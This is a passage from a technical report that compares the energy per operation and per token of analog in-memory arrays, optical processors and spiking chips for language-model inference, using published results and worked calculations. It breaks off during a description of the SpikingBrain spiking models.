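The next table shows energy per 8-bit operation for one array, with and without its converters. It assumes that each device has a conductance of 10 µS and receives 0.2 volts for 10 nanoseconds, four times, which takes 0.008 pJ per operation. Each conversion takes 6.5 pJ. The last column gives perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower is better. It comes from Chen and colleagues' simulations of LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model from Meta. The digital 8-bit version scores 5.47.

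| Rows in the array | Devices only | Devices and 12-bit converters | Perplexity, with a mix of 9-bit and 12-bit converters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 pJ | 0.110 pJ | 5.73 |
| 256 | 0.008 pJ | 0.059 pJ | 6.07 |
| 512 | 0.008 pJ | 0.033 pJ | 7.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 pJ | 0.021 pJ | 12.1 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 pJ | 0.014 pJ | 344 |

With 512 rows, the converters quadruple the energy per operation. More rows spread each conversion over more operations, but they soon ruin the model.

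A column's largest possible total grows in proportion to the number of rows, while its typical total grows only with the square root of that number. The converter has to cover the whole range. With 512 rows, a typical total fills about 1/23 of it, so the converter wastes four or five bits on values that hardly ever occur. Resistive arrays are also limited by the resistance of their wires, which lowers the voltage that reaches distant devices.

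### Why each extra bit costs four times as much

Using a more precise converter is expensive because of thermal noise, the random motion of electrons in every circuit. Trejo Pizzo (2026), in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*, gives the standard formula for the noise in a current:

σ² = 4 × *k* × *T* × *G* × Δ*f*

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, *k* and *T* are the same as in Landauer's formula, *G* is the conductance and Δ*f* is the range of frequencies that the circuit picks up. A measurement lasting *t* seconds picks up a range of about 1/(2*t*). The signal is *G* × *V*, and the device uses an energy of *E* = *G* × *V*² × *t*. Combining these gives

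*E* = 2 × *k* × *T* × (signal ÷ σ)².

Each extra bit of precision halves the smallest difference the circuit has to detect, so the noise must also halve relative to the signal, which takes four times the energy. The same rule holds for charge on a capacitor, where halving the noise takes four times the capacitance.

At room temperature, the formula gives a minimum of 0.0005 pJ for 8 bits, 0.14 pJ for 12 bits and 36 pJ for 16 bits. Going from 8 to 16 bits multiplies this minimum by about 65,000, while the energy a digital multiplier needs only rises about fourfold. Analog arithmetic therefore makes sense only for low-precision calculations, and it suits language models because they tolerate low precision unusually well.

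Practical 12-bit converters use nearly 50 times the thermal minimum energy. At lower precision, factors other than thermal noise account for most of the energy, which rises more slowly with each added bit. Chen and colleagues chose 9 and 12 bits because converter energy rises moderately around 9 bits and steeply around 12.

This rule also limits how much energy larger arrays can save. With four times as many rows, each conversion covers four times as many operations, but the typical total fills half as large a fraction of the range, so the converter needs one more bit. Once thermal noise determines the converter's energy, the extra bit cancels that saving.

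Chen and colleagues propose using precise converters only for the outputs where precision matters most. Their method estimates how strongly errors in each output affect the model's final predictions, then rearranges the weights so that sensitive outputs share the same arrays. This takes 75 seconds on one GPU for LLaMA-2-7B and adds no work when the model runs. With about a sixth of the conversions at 12 bits and the rest at 9, the modelled gain over digital hardware is 9.4-fold, but the average score on seven reasoning tests falls from 66.6% to 59.9%. With 80% of conversions at 12 bits, the score rises to 65.8% but the gain falls to 7.0-fold. The lower precision can't go much below 9 bits, because using 8 instead raises perplexity from 7 to 310.

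*IMC-CLINIC* instead clips the converter's range, which cuts off rare extreme totals but measures the common ones more finely. Chen and colleagues reject this because stretching the signal also makes analog noise worse. The distortion also varies with temperature, voltage and manufacturing differences, so software can't predict it well. But their accuracy results mostly leave out analog noise. When they add noise equal to 0.4 of a converter step, the model with the 9.4-fold gain has a perplexity of 44, which makes it useless.

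### From one array to a whole model

The sevenfold gain covers only the multiplications that use the model's weights. Digital circuits still have to do normalisation and other small operations. They also have to do the attention step, because its numbers change with every token. When Chen and colleagues modelled one layer of LLaMA-2-7B processing a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the digital part had only a twelfth as many operations as the analog part but used more energy.

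| One layer, 2,048-token prompt | Digital, 8-bit | Analog, 9-bit converters | Analog, 80% at 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications by the weights | 343 mJ | 33 mJ | 49 mJ |
| Attention and other digital work | 55 mJ | 55 mJ | 55 mJ |
| Total | 398 mJ | 88 mJ | 104 mJ |
| Gain | | 4.5 times | 3.8 times |

Even if the analog part used no energy, the gain over the digital baseline would be only 7.2-fold. That baseline is a 28-nanometre design with the same memory traffic as the analog one, and Chen and colleagues say it isn't meant to represent an optimised commercial chip.

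These results are for prefill, the most favourable phase for this design. The modelled chip's arrays hold only about 2 million weights, and one layer of the language model has 202 million, so the chip has to keep loading new weights from HBM. A long prompt spreads each load over many tokens, but in decode for a single user, the chip loads the whole layer for every token. At the modelled 3.97 pJ per bit, loading takes 6.4 mJ, while the multiplications take about 0.02 mJ in analog circuits or 0.16 mJ in digital ones. The energy gain from using analog circuits would be about 2% for a single user and roughly twofold for a batch of 64.

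Analog arrays can therefore save much energy in decode only if the weights stay in them permanently, which requires very dense memory. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026), a project with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, describes an analog array built from 3D flash, the stacked memory in solid-state drives. The array holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a model with 8 billion weights would fit in about 1,670 square millimetres, roughly the area of two H100 chips. The array is about half as dense as Taalas's HC1, but its owner can rewrite the weights.

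Even if the arrays holding the weights were perfect, the KV cache would remain in ordinary memory, so the gain in the earlier example with 64 long conversations would still be only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold.

### Putting the KV cache in the array

Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) address this remaining part in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*. They designed a circuit that stores the KV cache in analog arrays and does the attention calculation there. Each number is stored in a gain cell, which holds a voltage on a capacitor and uses a separate transistor to turn that voltage into a current. Reading doesn't disturb the stored charge, and writing is fast and causes little wear.

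For each new token, the circuit works as follows:

1. It writes the token's key into one array and its value into another, which takes 10 nanoseconds.
2. The token's query, a list of numbers that the model compares with every stored key, enters the first array as electrical pulses. A longer pulse represents a larger number.
3. Each column adds up its charge, which gives a score for one earlier token. A small circuit turns each positive score into a new pulse of matching length and drops the negative ones.
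4. These pulses go straight into the second array, where they weight the stored values. A counter measures the length of the pulses that come out.

The scores never become digital numbers, so the circuit avoids the usual converters. The whole process takes 65 nanoseconds.

For one attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) with 1,024 earlier tokens, the circuit uses 6.1 nanojoules per new token. The arrays and pulse circuits use 1.8 nanojoules, writing uses 0.3, and digital control and routing use 4, so even in this design two-thirds of the energy goes to digital circuits. Per operation, the analog part uses 0.007 pJ and the whole circuit uses 0.023 pJ.

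Leroux and colleagues compare this with three Nvidia processors and find 40,000 times less energy than a Jetson Nano, 70,000 times less than an H100 and 90,000 times less than an RTX 4090. The H100 figure implies that the GPU used about 5 mJ per token for one layer with 12 heads. A full cache for that layer is only about 3.1 megabytes at 16 bits, and reading it from HBM at 93 pJ per byte would take 0.3 mJ. The GPU must have spent most of its energy on something else, probably because such a small job for a single user leaves most of the chip idle. Compared with the energy of reading the cache alone, the gain would be about 4,000-fold. It would be about 1,000-fold if the GPU stored its cache in 4 bits, which is still more than the 3 bits the gain cells hold.

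A thousandfold gain on attention would save a lot of energy in long conversations. In the example with 64 of them, reading the cache takes 0.50 of the 0.67 J per token, so eliminating that energy would cut the total about fourfold. If analog arrays also handled the weights, the total would fall to about 0.01 J per token at the energy per operation in these two simulations, with about 8 mJ for the weights and 2 mJ for attention. The GPU uses 27 to 65 times as much, depending on which HBM figure is right. On paper, analog computing could therefore come fairly close to a hundredfold gain, but only if both designs worked at a scale that nobody has tried.

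Space is one obstacle. The caches for those 64 conversations contain 344 billion numbers, which would fill more than 400 chips the size of an H100 at Leroux and colleagues' cautious estimate of one square micrometre per cell. Stacking smaller cells in 12 layers, the densest option they consider, might reduce that to about ten chips.

The cells also leak charge, with a time constant of 5 milliseconds in the simulation. That is long enough if the model produces a token every microsecond or so, as Leroux and colleagues assume, because the oldest of 1,024 tokens then loses only about 15% of its value. But at 100 tokens a second, the cells would lose 86% of their charge between one token and the next. Cells made from oxide semiconductors can hold their charge for seconds, which still isn't long enough for a conversation in which a person stops to think. A practical system would have to refresh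 the cells regularly or keep a second copy of the cache elsewhere.

Leroux and colleagues built no hardware, so their energy figures come from circuit simulations of a silicon cell in a 28-nanometre process. Their area estimate instead assumes an oxide cell 19 times smaller. They tested accuracy in software on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The version with 124 million weights averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, against 43.0% for the original. The version with 1.5 billion weights scored 51.7%, against 55.1% for the original. It slightly beat an ordinary model they trained for equally long, so the loss may come from shorter training rather than from the circuit.

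### What fabricated chips have achieved

IBM has the strongest record in analog in-memory hardware. Its chips use phase-change memory, a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. A heating pulse can leave the material partly crystalline and partly glassy, which gives a range of conductances.

IBM researchers described two such chips in 2023, both made in a 14-nanometre process. One has 64 cores and is designed for general neural networks. The other has 35 million memory devices. Five of these chips together ran most of a speech-recognition model, storing 45 million weights in 140 million devices. Accuracy was close to that of the software version.

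The table converts published ratings to energy per operation. The resistive-memory result covers one array and its converters, and its rating comes from the title of a work that *3D-NAND-CIM* cites.

| Hardware | Operations per joule | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 64-core chip, fast mode | 9.8 trillion | 0.10 pJ |
| IBM 64-core chip, more accurate mode | 2.5 trillion | 0.40 pJ |
| IBM speech chip | Up to 12.4 trillion | 0.08 pJ |
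| Resistive-memory array, 8-bit | 20.7 trillion | 0.05 pJ |
| H100, advertised 8-bit peak at full power | 2.8 trillion | 0.35 pJ |

In its more accurate mode, IBM's 64-core chip has no advantage over the H100, which benefits from a much newer manufacturing process. The comparison favors the H100 by assuming peak speed, which GPUs rarely reach, but it also favors the analog chips because they don't have to store a large model. At three devices per weight, an 8-billion-weight model would need about 700 of the speech chips.

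Single arrays are often rated far higher. Chen and colleagues cite an analog array with 4,541 trillion operations per joule, and *3D-NAND-CIM* cites a fully digital one with 444 trillion. Designers often count operations on single bits, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 of those. If these ratings are for single-bit operations, they are equivalent to about 71 trillion and 7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, before including the energy used by the rest of a chip.

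Researchers have started to run language models on analog hardware too. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration on a 14-nanometre analog chip of ALBERT, a small model that classifies text rather than writing it. In *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), Feng, Ye and colleagues combined simulation with measurements from a cluster of 16 flash-based analog chips made in a 28-nanometre process. They tested how well models work despite errors, not how much energy the chips save.

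For mixture-of-experts models, IBM's evidence comes from simulation. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that Büchel and colleagues at IBM found these models scale better than ordinary ones on 3D analog arrays. Several layers of memory in these arrays share one set of converters, so only one layer in a stack can work at a time. This slows an ordinary model, which needs every layer for each token. A mixture-of-experts model needs only a few, and its idle experts take up cheap memory rather than expensive converters. This would remove much of the difficulty of keeping every expert's weights in place.

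### Noise, drift and wear

A language model usually writes each token based on the ones before it, so one wrong token can lead to more. Feng and colleagues therefore tried diffusion language models, which start with a masked passage and fill it in over several rounds. On their flash chips, these models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in the weights. Further tests suggested that this is because the models choose each word later, with more context, rather than because errors average out over the rounds. Running several rounds also takes more computation, which could cancel some of the energy saving.

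A more common remedy is to train the model with random noise added to its weights, so it learns to give good answers despite small errors. IBM's Büchel and colleagues did this on a large scale for language models. Chen and colleagues object that such training is too expensive for large modern models. Their objection is serious if every new model needs this training, but the cost matters less if millions of users share the trained model.

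Versions that take less computation leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) tested this in simulation on Llama 3.1 8B. The digital model scored 78.9% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The adapted model scored 75.3% with 4% noise, 67.7% with 6.7% noise, and 76.2% in a realistic simulation of phase-change memory. Li, Wu and Chen take a similar approach with models of 1 and 8 billion weights in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026). Their method accumulates small changes to the additional weights until they are large enough for an analog device to register.

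The 76.2% figure applies immediately after programming. Phase-change memory drifts because its glassy regions slowly settle and conduct less well. Conductance falls roughly as a power of time, dropping by the same percentage for each tenfold increase in age, so most of the change comes early. The chip can scale up its outputs to correct for drift that all devices share, but devices drift by different amounts, and the only full remedy is to reprogram them. To do this, an operator would have to take the chip out of service and have another copy of the weights.

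Many of these memories also wear out with rewriting. This hardly matters for weights, which change only when the operator installs a new model, but it matters a great deal for the KV cache. Trejo Pizzo, an independent researcher, puts the life of hafnium-oxide resistive memory at between a million and a billion writes. If a cache holds the latest 1,024 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, each cell changes about every ten seconds and would reach a million writes in about four months. He nevertheless projects that his design, which exists only on paper, would be several thousand times as energy-efficient per token as a GPU.

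Flash wears out sooner. In *LLM Inference in a Flash!*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite measurements of a long-context service that wrote 1.98 tebibytes of cache a day to a one-terabyte drive. The drive is rated for 750 terabytes of writes in its normal mode, so it would last less than a year. They propose storing a large, fixed dictionary of typical keys and values in flash. The system then describes each new key or value as a mixture of a few dictionary entries and writes only a short code. This cuts the changing data 15-fold with a limited loss of accuracy. Their model of the whole system predicts that it would use 2.7 times less energy than a conventional system for short contexts and 6.8 times less for long ones.

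### What Mythic and EnCharge offer

Mythic, an American startup, was selling an analog flash chip years before the current interest in language models. Its M1076 holds 80 million weights and was designed for jobs such as analysing video inside cameras. Mythic says the chip performs up to 25 trillion operations a second and typically draws 3 to 4 watts, which works out to about 0.12 to 0.16 pJ per operation at full speed. An 8-billion-weight model would need 100 of these chips to hold its weights.

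The company ran out of money in late 2022 and restarted with new investors. In December 2025 it raised $125 million and promised a hundredfold energy advantage over GPUs. The M1076's rating is only two to three times better than the H100's. Almost all of the promised advantage would therefore have to come from new chips, or from comparing them with a GPU that uses most of its energy to fetch weights.

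EnCharge announced its first product, the EN100, in May 2025. The company rates the laptop version at more than 200 trillion operations a second within 8.25 watts, or about 0.04 pJ per operation. Chen and colleagues' model gives the same figure for multiplications with 9-bit converters, the setting that loses the most accuracy. Like Mythic's figures, EnCharge's is the company's own rating, not a measurement of energy per token.

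The EN100 keeps its model in ordinary laptop memory and loads weights into the arrays as needed. A laptop usually serves one person at a time, so the chip should save much more energy when processing a long document than when generating an answer.

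## Can light do the arithmetic for less energy?

In theory, light could do the arithmetic of a very large language model with less than a hundredth of the energy a GPU uses, but nobody has measured a gain of that size. Lightmatter's processor, the most advanced with published figures, uses more energy per operation than an H100. Sending data between chips with light is much closer to practical use, but it would directly save less than 1% of the energy in the earlier example with 64 long conversations.

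### How light multiplies a vector by a matrix

In the simplest method, each input sets the brightness of a small light source, and each weight sets how much light a pixel lets through. If a source of brightness 4 shines on a pixel that passes half the light, the light that comes out has brightness 2, which is the product. A lens gathers the light from a line of pixels onto one detector, which adds up the products. Another lens can spread the light from each source over thousands of pixels, so a single input contributes to thousands of sums without extra wiring.

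The pixels usually belong to a spatial light modulator (SLM), a liquid-crystal panel like the one in a projector. Brightness, like conductance, can't be negative, so designers again have to subtract one result from another.

Other designs use interference. Light waves reinforce each other when they meet in step and cancel when they meet out of step. On a chip, an interferometer mixes two beams in proportions that depend on a small, adjustable delay in one of them. A mesh of interferometers with the right delays can multiply by any matrix. Different colours can also carry separate numbers through the same device without disturbing each other.

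### Why larger matrices need less energy per operation

Light arrives as photons, at random moments. A detector that should receive *N* photons is typically off by √*N*, so 10,000 photons give an error of about 1%. This error depends on the total light in the sum, so if a sum has twice as many terms, each term needs only half as much light for the same precision. A digital chip uses the same energy for each multiplication, however long the sum is.

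The electronics at both ends also benefit from size. A matrix of width *d* has *d* inputs and *d* outputs but *d*² weights. If the weights are already in place,

energy per multiply-add = (energy per input + energy per output) ÷ *d* + light + energy to hold the weight.

In *Optical Transformers*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023) estimated from existing components that fetching an input and turning it into light takes about 12.4 pJ, and that detecting, digitising and storing an output takes 8 pJ. In their simulations, a model of width 192 needed 1,500 photons per multiply-add to match 8-bit digital arithmetic. The table applies these values to a single matrix and compares the result with the 0.3 pJ they assumed for an A100.

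| Width of the matrix | Photons per multiply-add | Energy per multiply-add | Gain over 0.3 pJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 1,500 | 0.11 pJ | 3 times |
| 1,024 | 280 | 0.020 pJ | 15 times |
| 10,000 | 29 | 0.0021 pJ | 145 times |
| 100,000 | 3 | 0.00022 pJ | 1,300 times |

Light accounts for less than 1% of the energy in every row, and nearly all the rest goes to converters and memory. Anderson and colleagues count only the photons' energy, not the laser's losses, but even a laser that wasted 90% of its electricity would barely change the totals. Their baseline is fair, since an H100 at its advertised 8-bit peak uses about 0.7 pJ per multiply-add.

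### The predicted advantage for whole models

For small models, Anderson and colleagues expect an optical system to use about as much energy as a GPU. They predict a 140-fold energy advantage for a model with 530 billion weights and a width of 20,480, and an 8,500-fold advantage for a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion weights. These gains are smaller than those for a single matrix of the same width because attention has no fixed weights. The system has to load both sets of numbers that it multiplies each time, which takes a lot of energy for little arithmetic.

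Models haven't grown the way this forecast assumed. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, but most of them are in experts whose matrices measure only 7,168 by 2,048. With the same component figures, the gain on one such matrix would be about 40-fold.

The experiment behind the forecast was small. Anderson and colleagues used the screen of a 2016 Google phone, a spatial light modulator and a camera to calculate about 10,000 sums sampled from a small language model, one at a time. In the feed-forward layers they kept only the 400 largest weights in each sum, and a computer added up the pixel values. They averaged repeated runs to remove the photon noise, then simulated whole models with the remaining errors. The simulated models performed nearly as well as digital ones. The largest had 416 million weights, so the forecast for 530 billion is a long extrapolation.

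They also expected digital chips to become ten times as efficient every seven years, which would leave optics well ahead after a decade of development. Nvidia's chips have become at least ten times as efficient on DeepSeek R1 in about four years.

### Lightmatter's processor

The American company Lightmatter described its photonic processor in *Nature* in April 2025. The processor has four optical cores, each of which multiplies its inputs by a 128 × 128 matrix. Light carries the inputs, but electronic circuits add up the products (*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*).

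According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the processor ran the image model ResNet, the text model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy approaching that of 32-bit digital arithmetic and no retraining. It also produced Shakespeare-like text, according to Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light*. The processor uses a 16-bit format in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor. An amplifier boosts each analog total before it is converted to digital, so that a simpler converter can still pick up small differences.

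The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, or about 1.2 pJ per operation. An H100 uses about 0.7 pJ per operation at its advertised 16-bit peak. Lightmatter doesn't say whether the 78 watts include the laser's electricity. If the laser turns a fifth of its electricity into light, it needs 8 watts. The 1.2 pJ figure leaves out the rest of the server, which has two ordinary processors for up to eight photonic ones. Control circuits inside the package have to stabilise about a million optical components, because small temperature changes alter how the components behave.

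The achievement is therefore accuracy on real models, which earlier optical chips lacked, and not a saving in energy.

### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Microsoft's machine avoids most conversions by keeping the signal analog for many steps. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, describe a loop in which 16 tiny LEDs shine through spatial light modulators (SLMs) onto 16 detectors. Analog circuits process the detectors' signals and use them to drive the LEDs again. Each trip around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. After about nine trips the signals settle, and a converter digitizes the answer. Small errors tend to shrink on the next trip, which corrects some of the noise.

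The hardware holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small models in turn. It classified images of handwritten digits and clothing and matched its digital simulation on 99.8% of them. But in the 256-weight version, ordinary digital layers before and after the loop held about 12,700 weights, roughly 50 times as many as the optics.

Kalinin and colleagues project that a future machine could perform 500 trillion operations per joule (0.002 pJ each), over 100 times the GPU figure they use. It would hold 100 million weights in 25 modules, each about 4 centimetres across, and use no more than 800 watts. That is about 400,000 times as many weights as the present hardware holds, and the machine would have to run at 2 gigahertz, ten times the bandwidth of the present LEDs. The calculation covers the loop but not the digital layers around it.

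The loop also suits only models that apply the same layers repeatedly until the result stops changing. Researchers have built language models that reuse layers in a similar way, but a standard language model passes each token through a fixed series of different layers.

### UCLA's image generator

In *Optical generative models* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues at UCLA used light to produce images. A digital encoder turns random noise into a pattern on a spatial light modulator (SLM). Laser light picks up this pattern, and a second patterned surface then reshapes the light to form an image on a camera. The optical step could use as little as about 3 millijoules (mJ) per image, but only with a better SLM than the one they used. The table gives their energy estimates for each part.

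| | Handwritten digits | High-resolution Van Gogh-style art |
|---|---|---|
| Digital encoder | 0.003 to 0.033 mJ | 1.1 to 12.4 J |
| Input SLM, at 60 images a second | 30 to 58 mJ | 30 to 58 mJ |
| Input SLM, best available | Under 2.5 mJ | Under 2.5 mJ |
| Laser, for each colour | Under 0.8 mJ | Under 0.8 mJ |
| Camera, if a computer needs the image | 2 to 4 mJ | 2 to 4 mJ |
| Digital diffusion model, 1,000 steps | 140 to 1,580 mJ | 265 to 2,916 J |
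| Faster digital diffusion model | 7 to 79 mJ | 13 to 146 J |

The experimental system used a second SLM as the patterned surface, which roughly doubles the SLM energy. It therefore needed about 60 to 116 mJ for digits, probably more than the faster digital model. Chen and colleagues at UCLA also found that an even simpler, purely digital network with nine layers did about as well as their optical system, whose encoder has three layers. If the nine layers take three times the encoder's energy, the digital network needs at most 0.1 mJ.

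The saving is more useful for the art, at about 12-fold against the faster digital model. But the encoder, with 580 million weights, uses nearly all of the remaining energy. Much of the saving probably comes from producing the picture in one step instead of many, and a digital model trained to work in one step might save much of that energy too. The optical generator makes most sense in a headset, where the viewer sees the light directly and the device needs neither a camera nor a separate screen.

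### Optical language models in 2026

Lumai, a company that grew out of research at the University of Oxford, announced the first optical system to run language models with billions of weights in real time (Lumai, 2026). Its Iris Nova server runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on a processor that is part digital and part optical. Customers can already evaluate the server, so it is much closer to commercial use than the laboratory demonstrations.

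Lumai claims "up to 90% lower energy consumption than conventional architectures", which would be at most a tenfold gain. The comparison could be with an H100 or a much more efficient Rubin rack. The company recommends the technology for work limited by arithmetic, including prefill, according to GoPhotonics' *Lumai Unveils World's First Optical Computing System for Real-Time, Billion-Parameter LLM Inference*. This makes sense because prefill reuses each weight heavily.

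### Why decode is harder

Optical parts take up far too much room to hold a large model. Each of Lightmatter's four cores measures 14 by 25 millimetres and multiplies by 16,384 weights (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). That is about 47 weights per square millimetre, compared with nearly 10 million on Taalas's HC1. At Lightmatter's density, 70 billion weights would cover about 1,500 square metres. Microsoft's design saves space by using all three dimensions, but it would still need 17,500 modules for that many weights.

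Large devices also take more energy and material to make. *Green Light*, an October 2026 modelling study of optical accelerators for small devices, estimates that manufacturing the accelerators causes more carbon emissions per inference than running them. It is the first such study to count both sources of emissions.

A machine too small to hold all of a model's weights has to keep loading them from electronic memory. Lightmatter's processor would have to refill its cores more than a million times to apply 70 billion weights once. In decode for a single user, this reloading would leave almost no energy saving, as with analog arrays. Reloading liquid-crystal SLMs is also slow. Microsoft's 25 modules would need 700 sets of weights for one pass through a 70-billion-weight model, which would take 0.7 seconds at 1,000 changes a second.

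Hardware that keeps all the weights in place is efficient only at enormous speed. At 2 gigahertz, Microsoft's 17,500 modules would draw about 560 kilowatts. If each token passed through every matrix once, they could produce 2 billion tokens a second, more than the 1.6 billion a second that China was reportedly processing in March 2026. No electronic memory could supply the KV caches that fast. At lower speeds, the power needed to hold the weights is divided among fewer tokens. Anderson and colleagues assume 2 watts for every 10 million weights, or 14 kilowatts for 70 billion. A machine that produced 100,000 tokens a second would use 0.14 J per token just to hold the weights, half of what the GPU uses in the earlier example when HBM takes 32 pJ per byte.

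Conversion is unavoidable in ordinary language models, because the signal must return to electronics between layers for normalisation and other steps that light does poorly. The KV cache also stays in electronic memory, so the gain in the example with 64 long conversations would again be at most 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold.

### Moving data with light

An optical link moves data without doing any arithmetic on it. A modulator at one end turns bits into flashes of light, and a detector at the other end turns the flashes back into bits. The signals are digital, so the link avoids the precision problems of optical arithmetic. A fibre can carry them over many metres with little loss.

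Lightmatter now concentrates on this business. Its founder, Nick Harris, writes in *A New Kind of Computer* that data transfer would limit efficiency even if arithmetic used almost no energy. The company's Passage M1000, a base layer that connects chips with light, carries a total of 114 terabits a second. Patel and Singh class it as an early product. According to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, the company demonstrated four racks of production hardware in 2025.

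Optical links would directly save little energy in inference, because the links between eight GPUs use only about 0.002 J of the 0.28 to 0.67 J per token in the example with 64 long conversations. They could save more indirectly, by reducing the time GPUs wait for each other and by letting more GPUs share the experts of a very large model.

Light would save more if it could replace the electrical path between the HBM and the arithmetic units, which uses about two-thirds of the energy of each read. If an optical path used no energy, the total in the same example would fall from 0.67 to 0.28 J, a 2.4-fold gain. Real modulators and detectors would reduce that gain, and much of the path is short wires inside the processor, where light has the least advantage.

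## Do spiking chips save energy on language models?

So far, spiking chips have saved a modest amount of energy on small language models that serve one user at a time. In the best-documented measurement, a spiking system used 44% less energy per token than a small GPU. A busy data-centre GPU uses even less energy per token while running a model more than 80 times as large. Researchers also report savings of 7 to 43 times, but these are calculations rather than measurements, and the best-explained ones count only the energy used for arithmetic.

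### How a spiking neuron works

A spiking neuron keeps a running total. Each arriving spike adds the weight of its connection, and when the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike of its own and subtracts the threshold from the total. If the threshold is 1 and spikes arrive through connections with weights of 0.6 and 0.5, the total reaches 1.1, the neuron sends a spike, and 0.1 remains. In the common "leaky" version, the total also decays between time steps.

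Because a spike is all or nothing, the chip never has to multiply. It adds the weight if a spike arrives and does nothing otherwise. Event-driven hardware is designed so that each core keeps its weights in its own memory and works only when a message reaches it, so in principle the chip's energy use rises and falls with its activity.

But one spike carries very little information, so a neuron usually represents a number by how many times it fires over a series of time steps. In five steps it can fire between zero and five times, which gives six possible values. An ordinary chip can store any of those values in 3 bits and send all 3 bits at once.

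### The break-even point

Spiking saves energy if

time steps × share of neurons active in each step × energy per event < energy of the ordinary operation.

*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) estimates how few neurons must be active for a spiking network to save energy. It assumes that sending a spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 pJ, based on Intel's first Loihi chip. Each spike needs its own address and routing, so it takes more energy than a bit of ordinary data sent in a steady stream, which takes 0.25 pJ. If the spiking network runs for five time steps, the ordinary network sends 3 bits for 0.75 pJ, so the two break even when 0.75 ÷ (5 × 3), or 5%, of neurons are active at each time step. Including the energy for arithmetic and reading weights raises this to 5.7%.

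The calculation assumes that 80% of the values in the ordinary network are zero. Each of the other 20% needs at least one spike over the five steps, so on average at least 4% of the neurons have to fire in each step. The spiking network therefore uses less energy only if that average is between 4% and 5.7%.

The formula may overestimate the energy spiking chips use, because it counts the full routing energy for every connection. A chip that delivers a spike to a core once and uses it for hundreds of neurons there would spend much less energy on routing. Even then, it would read as many weights as an ordinary chip that skips zeros, because every non-zero value triggers at least one reading of its weights in either design. The remaining advantage of spiking is that additions take less energy than multiplications.

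### A language model on Loihi 2

Loihi 2 is Intel's second neuromorphic research chip. It has 120 cores, each with its own memory and up to 8,192 neurons. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 24 of these chips to run a model with 370 million weights, designed to suit this kind of hardware. Every weight in its large matrices is either one fixed value, the negative of that value, or zero, so the chip only has to add, subtract or skip. The model also replaces attention with a memory of fixed size, so it has no KV cache that grows with the conversation.

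The neurons in this model send 16-bit numbers rather than all-or-nothing spikes. Loihi 2 allows this and still sends no message when the number is zero. The table gives energy in millijoules (mJ) per token for a single user. The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia GPU that draws up to 15 watts.

| Hardware and model | Writing, 500 tokens | Writing, 16,000 tokens | Reading, 500 tokens | Reading, 16,000 tokens |
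|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million weights | 405 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, Llama-style, 400 million | 723 | 1,200 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Jetson, Qwen2, 500 million | 791 | 1,200 | 17.9 | 5.3 |
| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 10,100 | 9,800 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| H100, ordinary transformer, 370 million | 5,500 | 8,200 | 11.3 | 3.8 |

Loihi 2 used about half as much energy as the Jetson to write short texts and a third as much to write long ones. It also used far less than the H100, which is badly suited to running such a small model for one user. But the H100 used about a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2 to process long prompts, which give it enough parallel work.

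The comparison with the Jetson doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the chip. The Jetson ran ordinary transformers with 16-bit numbers instead of the new model, whose software didn't work on it. The Loihi 2 figure leaves out the first and last layers, which convert tokens to numbers and back. Abreu and colleagues estimate that the last layer would need seven more chips. If these drew as much power as the others, energy per token would rise to about 520 mJ, and the saving against the Jetson on short texts would fall below 30%.

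The model also scored poorly on six language tests, averaging 39.6%, against 41.1% for an ordinary transformer of the same size and 51.1% for Qwen2. On two of the tests, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, it did no better than guessing.

The measurements also suggest that energy use does not follow activity very closely. Multiplying energy per token by speed gives 25 watts while the system reads a prompt, when all 24 chips are working, and 17 watts while it writes, when only one chip works at a time, so idle power evidently accounts for most of the energy. Scaling up from a single chip had given an estimate of just 59 mJ per token, and Abreu and colleagues think further optimisation could bring the full system close to that.

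Even 59 mJ would not be exceptional. NorthPole, which is brain-inspired but does not spike, used 24 mJ per token on a model with 3 billion weights. A B200 serving 512 users takes 151 mJ per token on a model with 32 billion weights.

### SpikingBrain

Much larger spiking models exist, but they run on GPUs. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, converted Qwen2.5, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights, into two spiking models with 7 and 76 billion. They first turn each value into a whole number of spikes:

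spike count = value ÷ threshold, rounded, where threshold = average size of the values ÷ 3.

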